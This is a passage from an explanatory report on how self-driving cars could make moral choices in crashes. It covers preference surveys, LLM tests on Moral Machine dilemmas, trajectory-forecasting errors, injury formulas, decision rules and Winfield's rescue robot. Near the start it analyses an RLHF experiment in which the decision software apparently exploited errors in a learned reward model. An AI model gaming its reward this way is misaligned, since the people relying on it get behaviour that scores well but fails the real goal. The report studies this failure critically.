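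With human feedback, the utilitarian version gave the correct answer in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). Without it, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 90.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40 and appears to be the highest point on a training curve, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The "Kantian" version reliably learned to maintain course, but a program that ignored every scenario could do the same, and Mbrice and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the training worked.

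They blame the utilitarian version's failure on what the raters valued. In their view, the two raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked redirecting harm, and the software faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". People do often judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, so this could partly explain the failure, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

The trained software never swerved left, although always swerving left would have been correct in half of all the scenarios. A dislike of redirecting harm doesn't explain this pattern well, because a rater who felt that way should object to swerving in either direction, yet the software still swerved right. Self-sacrifice doesn't explain it well either. The written rules count only pedestrian casualties, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would usually have been correct.

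A simpler explanation is that the reward model learned very little from a tiny amount of data and the decision software then exploited its mistakes. As Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, two raters are very few for this method, which relies on many comparisons to average out individual quirks. Their graph shows the learned reward levelling off while performance by the utilitarian standard keeps getting worse. In the caption, they attribute this to "overfitting to human preference noise", which is different from faithfully learning what people value.

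The comparison run shows that the problem lies in the human feedback or the reward model, but not whether the raters' values or noise caused it. To find out, the researchers could generate artificial preferences from the utilitarian rule and train on the same number of pairs. If the software still failed, the raters' values would not be to blame. The researchers could also measure how well the software predicts human choices left out of its training, because agreement with a utilitarian answer key is the wrong test of whether it has learned from people who may not be utilitarians. For now, we learn more from the experiment about the difficulty of training on very little feedback than about human ethics.

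### Judging the agent and the deed as well as the outcome

The philosopher Veljko Dubljević thinks trolley-style choices leave out much of what people normally judge. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he proposes starting instead from the agent-deed-consequence model, which he developed with Eric Racine. According to this model, people quickly judge the person acting, their deed and its consequences as positive or negative, and then combine the three judgments. For example, breaking a traffic law is a negative deed, but good intentions and a good result can make it acceptable overall.

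This is more realistic than counting casualties, and it explains why the same manoeuvre can seem fine in one situation and outrageous in another. But it is difficult to program into a car. Swerving towards the cyclist at the crossing has a better expected outcome than braking in the lane, but it is a worse deed if endangering a bystander is wrong. The model needs weights to settle this, just as a cost function does. The agent is also hard to identify, since the software has no character to evaluate and the passenger may be asleep.

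Large language models are trained on text containing many human judgments, so researchers have also tested them on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models broadly favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their choices tended to be more uncompromising. When Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the test to 52 models, larger open models generally came closer to human answers, but newer versions did not always come closer than older ones.

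All of these models are now old, and their successors may answer differently. But the tendency to be uncompromising matters for any system that learns from majorities. If three-quarters of people would spare the younger group, a car that always takes the more popular option spares that group every time, and the quarter who disagree have no influence. A car could instead choose at random in those proportions, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it to follow the minority view in a random quarter of its crashes. A model may also have seen the survey results during training, so its agreement with them is poor evidence of good judgment.

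### From "people prefer" to "the car should"

Even perfect data on public preferences wouldn't by itself establish what a car ought to do. Paulo and colleagues discuss at length an attack on the Moral Machine website by the philosopher John Harris, who says this approach is like finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the website's creators, thinks citizens should be able to voice their preferences, especially where the experts disagree, but he says the aim was never to settle the matter by polling.

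The argument from preferences needs a further premise. The most practical of several candidates is that people won't accept cars whose choices appal them. Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' work would be useless if the public rejected their solutions and refused to use the cars. This is a reason to find out what would cause outrage, but not to think that the public is right. The website's data suit this argument fairly well, because the visitors probably resemble early buyers of self-driving cars. However, Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project itself hinders the technology.

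Another possible premise is the democratic one that everybody should have a say in how self-driving cars distribute risk, because the cars put everybody on the road at risk. This seems right, but a vote among informed citizens is very different from a click in an online game, and a majority can use its vote against a minority. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly. They think a majority's view should carry weight except in cases like this, and that constitutional rights should limit what a majority can turn into law.

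Preferences might also be evidence about what is right, just as the accounts of many independent witnesses are evidence about what happened. Harris would reply that the website collects thoughtless reactions. Paulo and colleagues answer that moral philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than anyone else's, and that the order and wording of questions influence experts too. That is a fair point against Harris, but it doesn't make the public's answers reliable, and the answers on age changed so much that they are not very convincing evidence.

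In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that preferences like those from the Moral Machine can't directly determine policy, but that policymakers shouldn't disregard them. Their method adapts an idea from John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

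As Hölzer describes it, policymakers first screen the survey results to remove bias, for instance by including an option for equal treatment. They then compare what remains with moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, a later paper on health care, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums, which they say often miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

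Paulo and Kirchmair would add human rights as a tie-breaker, and Hölzer shows how this would work for age. The surveys give no clear answer on whether a car should take age into account, and the theories disagree, since a Kantian forbids it and a utilitarian doesn't. Human rights include a right against discrimination, which in most jurisdictions covers age, so the car should ignore people's ages.

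Hölzer likes the proposal but has three doubts about it. Policymakers seem only to add up support from the public and from theories, whereas Rawls wanted judgments and theories to correct each other. The tie-breaker may also count an argument twice, since the Kantian objected to age discrimination for much the same reason. And rights can rule out a policy without showing which of the remaining ones is best.

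The method probably works well for age, gender and status, where policymakers can tell engineers to leave a factor out. It helps less at the crossing. The surveys offer some support for A, because people seem to prefer inaction and many would give less protection to someone who broke the law. But utilitarians choose C, many deontologists choose A, and the contractualist rules that compare individual risks lead to B. Human rights don't obviously exclude any of these options.

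The surveys also lack the information a planner most needs. People who chose between certain deaths did not say how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to reduce a pedestrian's risk from 0.36 to zero. Researchers could ask them that, and Krügel's German survey, which presented ordinary traffic situations with small risks, is a closer model than the Moral Machine.

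## How well can a car predict how others will respond to what it does?

In the crossing example, every collision probability came from an invented table. A real planner has to calculate these probabilities in a fraction of a second, from a forecast of where everyone nearby will be. Some of those people will respond to what the car does. If the car swerves left (B), the oncoming driver may brake, steer away or not notice in time, and the risk to both vehicles depends on which.

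### From past positions to possible futures

Forecasting software starts with each road user's recent movements and a map of the lanes and crossings. Researchers compare methods on large public collections of recorded traffic. *TrajFlow* (2025) explains that in Waymo's collection, the software gets one second of movement and forecasts the next eight. In Argoverse 2, another collection, it gets five seconds and forecasts the next six.

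A single prediction can be badly misleading. If a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to wait or to cross, averaging the two futures puts her in the middle of the road. Forecasting models therefore produce several futures for each person, usually six, and assign each a probability.

The most common measure of accuracy is final displacement error, the distance between where someone was predicted to be at the end of the forecast and where they actually were. When a model predicts six possible futures, researchers normally count only the one closest to what happened. The forecast is a miss if even that one is too far off, which on the nuScenes benchmark means more than 2 metres, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

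### How quickly the error grows

*Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) reports errors on Waymo's data at three points in time. The table gives the final error of the closest of six predicted futures for one version of the forecaster.

| Seconds ahead | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 m | 0.31 m | 0.59 m |
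| 5 | 1.32 m | 0.64 m | 1.17 m |
| 8 | 2.55 m | 1.21 m | 2.36 m |

The prediction error for vehicles roughly quadruples between three seconds ahead and eight, partly because small errors in estimating motion grow with time. If the software misjudges a car's acceleration by 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after one second but 3.2 metres after eight. People also have more time to turn or change their minds.

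*CounterScene* (2026), a learned traffic simulator, had a final error on the nuScenes data of 0.17 metres after one second, 0.41 after two and 0.81 after three. The two sets of results use different data and methods, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that a planner that predicts two seconds ahead works with errors of up to about half a metre in ordinary traffic.

Counting only the closest of the six predicted futures overstates the software's accuracy, because a planner can't know in advance which one will be closest. On Argoverse 2, *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) reports an average error, six seconds ahead, of 1.31 metres for the closest of the six and 4.05 metres for the one the software rated most likely.

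A planner may not have time to consider all six futures. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) notes that many commercial systems use no more than three. Its own forecaster missed 12% of the time with six futures and 20% with three.

The probabilities matter even more to a planner that multiplies them by harm. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes an Argoverse score that tests them. The score adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability that the software gave to the predicted future closest to what happened. For Ren and colleagues' forecaster, the penalty averages 0.64, which corresponds to a p of about 0.2, compared with 0.17 if all six futures were rated equally likely. The probabilities may be more useful than this suggests, since several of the six futures can lie close together, but they are a weak basis for distinguishing a risk of 0.12 from one of 0.15.

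Forecasts are also worse when people influence each other. In Waymo's 2025 contest for forecasting interacting road users together, the winning system, also from *Mode-as-Sequence*, missed 38% of the time overall and 49% for cyclists, the hardest group to forecast. By comparison, if two separate forecasts each missed 12% of the time independently, at least one would miss in about 23% of cases. Some increase was inevitable because the contest uses harder scenes and the system's six predicted futures have to cover combinations of movements, but emergencies involve this same kind of interaction.

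### What happened, and what would happen if

All these tests compare a forecast with a recording, so they measure how well the software predicts people's responses to what the recorded drivers did. But a planner must predict how people will respond if the car takes a particular trajectory, including one that few human drivers would have taken.

Suppose a driver wants to cut into the next lane, where half of the drivers would slow down to make room and half would not. Human drivers can usually tell which is which, so out of 100 opportunities they cut in front of 40 of the 50 drivers who would make room and only 2 of the 50 who would not. In recordings of these lane changes, the other driver makes room in 40 of 42 cases, or 95%. Software trained on the recordings may predict that cutting in will make people brake. If the car then cuts in without making this distinction, only half of the drivers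 will make room.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show how a related mistake can cause a crash. They simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, one driven by a human at 8 m/s and the other by software at 5 m/s. The slower car would normally give way, but its planner evaluates the option of accelerating hard to get through first. A forecasting model given this whole plan predicts that the human will always yield and that the cars will never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated what would actually follow, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise often braked much later than predicted.

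The forecaster went wrong because it treated the car's plan as evidence of what the other driver would do. In normal traffic, a slower car keeps accelerating through a junction mainly when the other driver is already giving way, so knowing that it will accelerate all the way is a strong clue that the other driver will yield. But a real driver can't see the plan and can respond only to what the car has done so far.

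Tang and colleagues propose a test for this fault. Changing the later part of the car's plan should not change the forecast for earlier moments, because nobody can react to something that hasn't happened yet. Trajectron++, a leading forecaster at the time, failed the test on real traffic data. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, since a forecaster that uses the later part of the plan as a clue scores better on recorded traffic.

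The same mistake could change the choice at the crossing. Suppose the oncoming driver has a 75% chance of reacting in time to a swerve left, and the probability of a collision is 0.1 if she does and 0.9 if she doesn't. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.3, the figure in the table. Software that treats her reaction as certain would use 0.1. The expected harm of B would then fall from 0.15 to 0.07, and a car that minimises expected harm would swerve into her lane instead of towards the cyclist.

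### Forecasts that include the car's own plan

The car's influence can't be ignored, because other people respond to what it does. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) introduced models that forecast everyone else's movements given a possible trajectory for the car. In an example from *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the software forecasts that another vehicle will pass first if the car plans to stop, and that it will yield if the car plans to go. A vehicle can also affect others indirectly. When *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) changed one vehicle's path, a second vehicle got further ahead, which allowed a third to set off earlier.

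It takes a lot of computing to make a new forecast for every candidate trajectory. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, reduce the cost by assuming that people respond to the general manoeuvre and not to its exact details. Their planner works in four steps:

1. It combines paths along the current lane and the neighbouring ones with five target speeds, and keeps a small, varied set of manoeuvres.
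2. It forecasts how everyone else would respond to each manoeuvre.
3. It adjusts each manoeuvre to improve its score for things like safety and comfort, minus a penalty for moving away from the original version. Without the penalty, the planner could end up relying on people's response to a different manoeuvre.
4. It selects the adjusted manoeuvre with the best score.

The forecaster predicts everyone's movements in short steps, each time replacing its prediction for the car with the car's planned step. In the forecast, other people therefore respond only to what the car has already done, as Tang and colleagues require. This doesn't correct for the fact that recorded drivers chose when to manoeuvre. If a driver pulled out because someone nodded or waved, the software has no record of that signal and may still treat the manoeuvre as the cause of what others did next.

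A company with its own driverless fleet is better placed to deal with this because it can record everything that influenced the software's decision to pull out. It could then compare people's responses to similar manoeuvres without worrying that the decision depended on an unrecorded cue, such as a nod. It could not do the same for emergency swerves, because the fleet rarely makes them.

Distelzweig and colleagues report the best results so far on two driving simulators, nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in scenes where people have to respond to each other. The strongest earlier planners on nuPlan that considered other road users assumed everyone would continue at a constant velocity, and some learned planners did worse in interactive scenes than a program that just followed its lane. The new result suggests that forecasting responses now improves driving, but the results in both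 simulators depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react. The planner's manoeuvres also start from ordinary lanes, so it might not consider an emergency swerve onto the hard shoulder.

Game-theoretic planners treat other road users as decision-makers with their own aims. One method finds each road user's best response to everyone else's current plan, and repeats this until nobody would gain by changing. Distelzweig and colleagues mention BIBeR as a planner of this type. But when two cars are heading for the same gap, there are two stable outcomes, because either can go first as long as the other yields. If the planner predicts that the other driver will yield, and that driver expects the planner's car to yield, the cars collide. The planner can also be wrong about a driver who hasn't seen its car, because that driver isn't responding to it.

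Learned world models generate the whole scene step by step, so engineers can try an action in the model and see what follows. *PV-WM* (2026) simulates vehicles together with pedestrians' body movements, using 15 joints per person, which might help because people often turn before they step out. *CounterScene* lowered the final error by 30% after one second and 21% after three, compared with the best earlier method it tested. These gains are again in closeness to recordings, which don't show what the cyclist would have done if the driver had swerved. A world model can therefore match recordings very closely and still predict the cyclist's response wrongly.

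### The freezing robot

Some planners fail in the opposite way, by not accounting for cooperation. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem. A robot in a crowd forecasts each person's movements separately, and the forecasts spread out over time until they cover all the space ahead. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour.

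Suppose a car plans to pass someone with a gap of half a metre, and its sideways forecast error follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, the chance of hitting the person is about 0.6%. At 0.8 metres, it is about 27%. If the car has to pass four such people and the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is about 2.5% with the smaller standard deviation and 71% with the larger. A planner with a maximum acceptable risk of a few per cent would accept the manoeuvre with the smaller standard deviation and reject it with the larger, even if the people were standing in the same places.

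More accurate forecasts of individuals would solve only part of the problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that a robot can freeze even when it predicts exactly where each person is heading. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap, and the robot has to go all the way round them. A human would keep walking and expect someone to make room. In one run in a university cafeteria, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

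Trautman's remedy is to forecast everyone's paths together, including the robot's. The software multiplies the individual forecasts by a factor for each pair at each moment:

factor = 1 − α × exp(−d ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, α is between 0 and 1, and h sets the safety margin. If α is close to 1, the factor is almost zero when two paths meet and close to 1 when they are far apart. The most probable combination of paths is therefore one in which everybody gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path in that combination.

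In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared robot planners that expected people to cooperate with one that didn't, over 488 runs in a cafeteria. The planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. At close to one person per square metre, the robot that expected cooperation did about as well as one a person steered remotely. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, but the difference between the planners is large.

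A car that wrongly expects people to make room may kill someone, whereas a slow robot that makes the same mistake may bump into them. But a car that never expects people to make room may be unable to join a busy road, and stopping suddenly in traffic is also risky. The best compromise is probably to move slowly enough that the car can still stop if nobody gives way. That works in a merge or a car park, but in an unavoidable crash the car can no longer wait to see what people do.

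### Why emergencies are the hardest case

Emergencies are short, which makes it easier to predict what other vehicles will do during them. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road can stop in about two seconds, and in that time a vehicle's momentum largely determines where it goes. Most drivers also need a second or so to react, so assuming that other vehicles will carry on as before may work quite well in the first moments.

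Prediction works less well for people on foot because they have little momentum. A frightened pedestrian may stop dead, jump back or run. After one second, someone who freezes and someone who runs can easily be two metres apart, which is more than the width of most cars. The pedestrian's reaction may also depend on what the car does, since a swerve to the left could make her jump back to the right.

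Software has few examples of such reactions to learn from. In the Waymo data that Demmler and colleagues used, pedestrians and cyclists make up only about 14% of the forecasts in the validation set, and near-crashes involving them must be a tiny fraction of that. Average errors also hide rare failures. If 990 forecasts are off by 0.2 metres and ten are off by 5 metres, the average is just under 0.25 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore counts how many errors exceed a set limit and reports how large they are. This is more useful to an emergency planner, because the ten bad forecasts may include the child who ran into the road.

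Many emergencies also begin when somebody breaks a rule. One version of Demmler and colleagues' forecaster derived vehicles' likely destinations from legal routes on the map. It did better than the original when vehicles ended up within a metre of a legal route, but worse when they strayed more than about 1.5 metres from one, as in an illegal U-turn. A version that combined these destinations with the original's did better, at least for deviations of up to 3 metres. This weakness is a problem for a planner with a moral rule about fault, because its forecasts are worst for the people whose fault it has to judge.

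The car may not see a person until the last moment. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) found that blocked views increased forecasting errors for pedestrians. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the average error fell, but only because some of the riders who were hardest to forecast had disappeared from view. A planner that adds up expected harm would likewise get a lower total if it failed to notice someone. Engineers can program the car to slow down near a parked van in case somebody is hidden behind it, but once it is too late to stop, the mere possibility that somebody is there is a poor reason to choose one direction over another.

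Finally, the car's own movements become harder to predict when its tyres are near their limits. Braking and steering share the same grip:

(braking force)² + (sideways force)² ≤ (available grip)²

If braking uses 90% of the grip, about 44% remains for steering, because 0.9² + 0.44² is roughly 1. Full braking leaves almost none. The car can only estimate the available grip, which depends on the tyres and the road surface. If a wet patch halves the grip, braking from 50 km/h takes about 25 metres instead of 12, and a swerve that looked possible may not be. The car's forecast of the outcome is then wrong even if everyone else behaves as predicted.

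### When there is no separate forecast

The moral rules described so far need a list of people, with a probability of collision for each. An end-to-end driving model may not produce this list. *PAVE* (2025) sets a typical task. The model receives camera images and the car's last six seconds of movement, and outputs 100 positions for the next five seconds. This output doesn't include the probability of hitting the cyclist. Without such probabilities, the car can't calculate the expected harm it is supposed to minimise, or check whether it is within a limit on moved risk.

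The forecasts may still exist inside the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments that located internal predictions of other vehicles' movements and altered them. When the researchers changed a prediction to put another vehicle in the car's path, the car slowed down or moved to avoid it. This is good evidence that the predictions influence the plan, at least in the examples given. But a moral rule would also need the predictions to have reliable probabilities and to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

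Engineers can also test a driving model without examining its internals. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) does this for models that accept written instructions. In one question, the car is turning left, and the model must plan a new trajectory for the next three seconds, supposing that a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing. Such questions show whether the car would respond to a pedestrian, but not what it expects the pedestrian to do in return.

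Researchers often score end-to-end models by how far a planned path is from the one a human driver took, but this is a poor measure of safety. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that continuing at the current velocity scored better than every model that didn't receive the car's own motion as an input. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision were typically closer to the human path (1.2 metres away) than plans from drives that the car completed (2.0 metres). Adjusting the plans by only a few centimetres raised one model's driving score by 16.5 points.

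A manufacturer could add a separate forecaster that scores the network's proposed trajectories before the car carries one out. This would restore the numbers needed to apply a moral rule, but the two systems might conflict. The network might propose gentle braking because pedestrians in its training data usually stop, while the forecaster predicts that the pedestrian ahead will run. Someone would have to decide in advance which system the car should follow.

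The alternative is to include the moral rule in training, as Li and Okhrin did with EthicAR's risk costs. The car then doesn't need to calculate a separate risk for each person while driving. But it learns the consequences of its actions from a simulator, and if the simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in, it will learn to cut in.

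## How well can a car predict injuries, and how far do errors change the moral choice?

Besides the probability of a collision, the planner has to estimate how badly the collision would injure each person. The crossing example assumed these harm scores, such as 0.4 for the pedestrian if the car brakes in its lane and 0.6 for the cyclist if the car swerves right.

### From impact speed to injury

The Munich planner calculates harm from a few physical quantities that a car can measure or guess. Geisslinger uses the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact, the part of the vehicle that takes it, and whether the person has a vehicle body around them. The calculation starts with delta-v. When A and B collide, the sudden change in A's speed is:

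Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two parties' directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction makes the change larger for the lighter party.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h brakes for about 6 metres, then hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Her change in velocity (delta-v) is 1,500 ÷ 1,575 × 10, or 9.5 m/s, while the car's is 0.5 m/s. If the same car hit a 15,000 kg lorry head-on, with both travelling at 10 m/s, the car's delta-v would be 18.2 m/s and the lorry's 1.8 m/s.

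An S-shaped logistic curve then converts delta-v into harm:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

H is the probability that someone's worst injury reaches at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 3 is serious and 6 is the highest level. Geisslinger took the constants from a statistical fit to US crash records, with separate curves for people with and without a vehicle around them. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

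With the illustrative, not fitted, values c₀ = 3.3, c₁ = 0.3 and c_area = 0, the pedestrian's harm is 0.39 at an impact speed of 10 m/s. It would be 0.27 at 8 m/s and 0.53 at 12 m/s, so a 20% difference in impact speed changes the harm by about a third. A wet patch that halved the car's grip would raise the impact speed from 10 to 12 m/s.

Pedestrian injury curves usually plot risk against the car's impact speed instead of delta-v. The two are nearly equal for a pedestrian, whose delta-v is 95% of the impact speed, or 98% if the car's mass is doubled. Evans and colleagues treat a pedestrian's risk as severe above a delta-v of 6.94 m/s, which corresponds to an impact at about 26 km/h. A curve seems a better basis for a moral choice than a limit like this, because impacts at 25 and 27 km/h do almost the same damage.

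### What the formula leaves out

Some of the gaps come from missing information. Geisslinger points out that a car has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment that vehicle has. At the crossing, one extra passenger in the oncoming car, facing the same risk as its driver, would raise the expected harm of swerving left (B) from 0.15 to 0.21. If the oncoming car were an empty robotaxi, the expected harm would fall to 0.09, and B would replace the swerve towards the cyclist (C) as the least harmful option in expectation.

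The crash records also made an impact on the driver's side look worse than the same impact on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger made the model symmetrical to remove this bias. The correction is reasonable, but if the passenger seat is usually empty, an impact there does cause less harm on average, and the corrected planner can no longer take that into account.

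The formula has no term for a pedestrian's posture, the height of the bonnet or what happens after the first impact. Someone whose head hits the kerb, or who lands in front of another vehicle, gets the same score as someone who rolls clear.

Geisslinger leaves out age to comply with rules against discrimination. This stops the planner from counting the years of life a person could lose, but it also stops it from using the medical fact that the same impact will hurt an 80-year-old more than a 25-year-old. If the cyclist were old and frail, and her true harm were 0.75 instead of 0.6, C would have an expected harm of 0.16, and a car that ignored her age would still swerve towards her. Ignoring age therefore protects frail people less than a more accurate forecast would. But an accurate forecast would steer cars away from the old and towards the young, and would need a reliable way to tell them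 apart.

Because Geisslinger and colleagues don't rank death above lifelong disability, very severe crashes also get nearly the same score. On the illustrative curve, a delta-v of 22 m/s gives a harm of 0.96 and 30 m/s gives 0.997, although the faster impact is much more likely to kill. The curve is wrong at the bottom too, where it gives a harm of 0.04 for no impact. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two stationary objects don't collide.

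### How large an error changes the choice?

If p is the chance of hitting the cyclist, the expected harm of C is 0.6p + 0.01, which exceeds B's 0.15 when p is above about 0.23. A car that minimises expected harm therefore swerves right if it estimates p at 0.2 and left if it estimates 0.24. An error in the harm score can also change the choice. With p at 0.2, the car switches to B if the cyclist's harm score is above 0.7, which corresponds to an extra 1.5 m/s (about 5 km/h) of delta-v on the illustrative curve.

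Braking in the lane (A) would have the lowest total only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian fell from 0.9 to below 0.325.

Suppose the errors in the collision probabilities for B and C are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The car would then choose B about 29% of the time. A utilitarian has good reason not to be alarmed, since such a small error can change the choice only when B and C are almost equally good. If the true chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.25 and the car estimates 0.2, it causes an expected harm of 0.16 when it could have caused 0.15. The extra expected harm can never exceed the sum of the errors in the two options' expected harms.

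The other rules respond differently to the same forecast:

| Rule | Choice when the chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.2 | When the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | C | Above 0.23, to B |
| Above all, avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists | B | Below 0.10, to C |
| Minimise the highest individual risk | B | Below 0.10, to C |
| Munich risk cost with equal weights | B | Never, as long as a collision is possible |
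| Move no more than 0.05 of risk onto anyone who was safe | A | At 0.083 or below, to C |
| Always brake in lane | A | Never |

Minimising expected harm is the rule most sensitive to errors here, but errors can cause much more harm under some of the others. Under the limit of 0.05 on moved risk, if the car estimates a 0.26 chance of hitting the oncoming car, that driver's risk is 0.052, so the car must brake in its lane, with an expected harm of 0.36. If it estimates 0.24, the risk is 0.048, and the car may swerve left, with an expected harm of 0.13. This difference of two percentage points largely determines the pedestrian's risk. Leben's maximin rule has the same weakness, as the case of the four pedestrians and the wall showed.

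Geisslinger's simulations show that a stricter limit on forecast risk doesn't always reduce harm. Lowering the maximum acceptable risk from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cut the total harm over 2,000 scenarios from 14.13 to 12.00, but lowering it further to one in a million raised the total to 12.73. He attributes the increase to the simulated road users, who don't react to the car, so slowing down or stopping can cause extra crashes.

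Errors about the cyclist can still affect the Munich risk cost, even though its maximin term ignores probability. The term depends on whether the planner treats a collision as possible at all, and the planner's forecasts are a poor guide to this. They use normal distributions, which never quite reach zero, so unless engineers set a cut-off, they give a small probability even to collisions that could not happen.

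Vague forecasts can also favour some people over others. For example, a car 2 metres wide is approaching two people, one forecast to be in the middle of its path and the other 2 metres to the side of that point. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of half a metre, the car has about a 95% chance of hitting the person straight ahead and a 2% chance of hitting the person at the side. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the chances are 38% and 24%, so the planner has much less reason to avoid the person straight ahead. Geisslinger suggests that greater uncertainty about underrepresented groups might help to counter bias against them, but on these figures it would help only people beside the car's path.

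Tolksdorf (2026) warns that detecting a pedestrian late can also lead to wrong decisions about whether to intervene at all.

### Do simple rules avoid the forecast?

A car can brake in its lane without using harm scores or comparing swerves, but it still has to predict a collision to know when to brake. If it brakes hard for everyone who walks near the kerb, the cars behind may run into it. Waiting until the pedestrian is in the road leaves it less distance to stop, because at 50 km/h it travels about 7 metres every half second.

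Other duties that seem simple also require forecasts. The Stanford rules against collisions don't use harm scores, but they still need collision probabilities. To follow the duty not to move danger onto someone who was safe, the car must work out who would have been safe if it had braked in its lane, so it has to forecast a path it may never take.

Somebody also has to predict how well a rule will work before adopting it. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues that a quick moral rule saves time only by leaving out the work that produced it, such as reasoning or long experience. He says that anyone who follows such a rule relies on an "optimistic conservatism", since further thought might have found a better outcome. Braking in lane, for example, would be a bad rule on a road where swerving was nearly always safe. But engineers can test a rule in advance on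 thousands of crashes, which lets many of the random errors average out, whereas a planner in an emergency has to act on its current estimate.

### A robot with two people to save

Some roboticists have taken the opposite approach and built machines that predict the consequences of each action before choosing one. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield says this approach is more practical because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

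*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. Every half second, it tests about 30 possible actions, simulating 10 seconds of each. It can do this because it runs about 600 times faster than real time.

The engine scores each action's danger to the robot and to the human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. In one example, both are near a hole in the ground, and the human is walking towards it. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it goes straight on, both fall in and score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human before she reaches the hole, and both score 4. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for her,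 which here is turning right.

Winfield and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had the consequence engine, and simpler robots that could not detect the hole stood in for humans. On its own, the robot with the engine avoided the hole in every run. When one "human" robot headed for the hole, the robot with the engine always intercepted it in time.

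The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once and gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post that there was clearly time to save one. In the failed runs, the robot started towards one "human", switched to the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

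The robot's predictions were good enough for a rescue. It failed because it chose again every half second, and its program did not favour finishing a rescue it had started. A commenter on Winfield's post quotes a passage from Isaac Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots that face two equal harms choose one at random and stick to it.

A car could waver in the same way if its planner compared B and C afresh several times a second. With totals as close as 0.13 and 0.15, small changes in the forecast could turn the wheels left and right repeatedly until the tyres lost their grip and the car hit the pedestrian anyway. Engineers could prevent this by adding a penalty for switching, so that the planner kept its current manoeuvre unless another was better by, say, 0.05. The penalty should be small enough that the car can still change course if the cyclist suddenly brakes.

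The experiment was also much easier than driving in traffic. An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, a laptop ran the simulations, and the researchers programmed in the hole beforehand. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the engine relies on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going. A later version, on humanoid robots, tested a sample of actions instead of every action on a grid.

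### How much calculation does a moral theory need?

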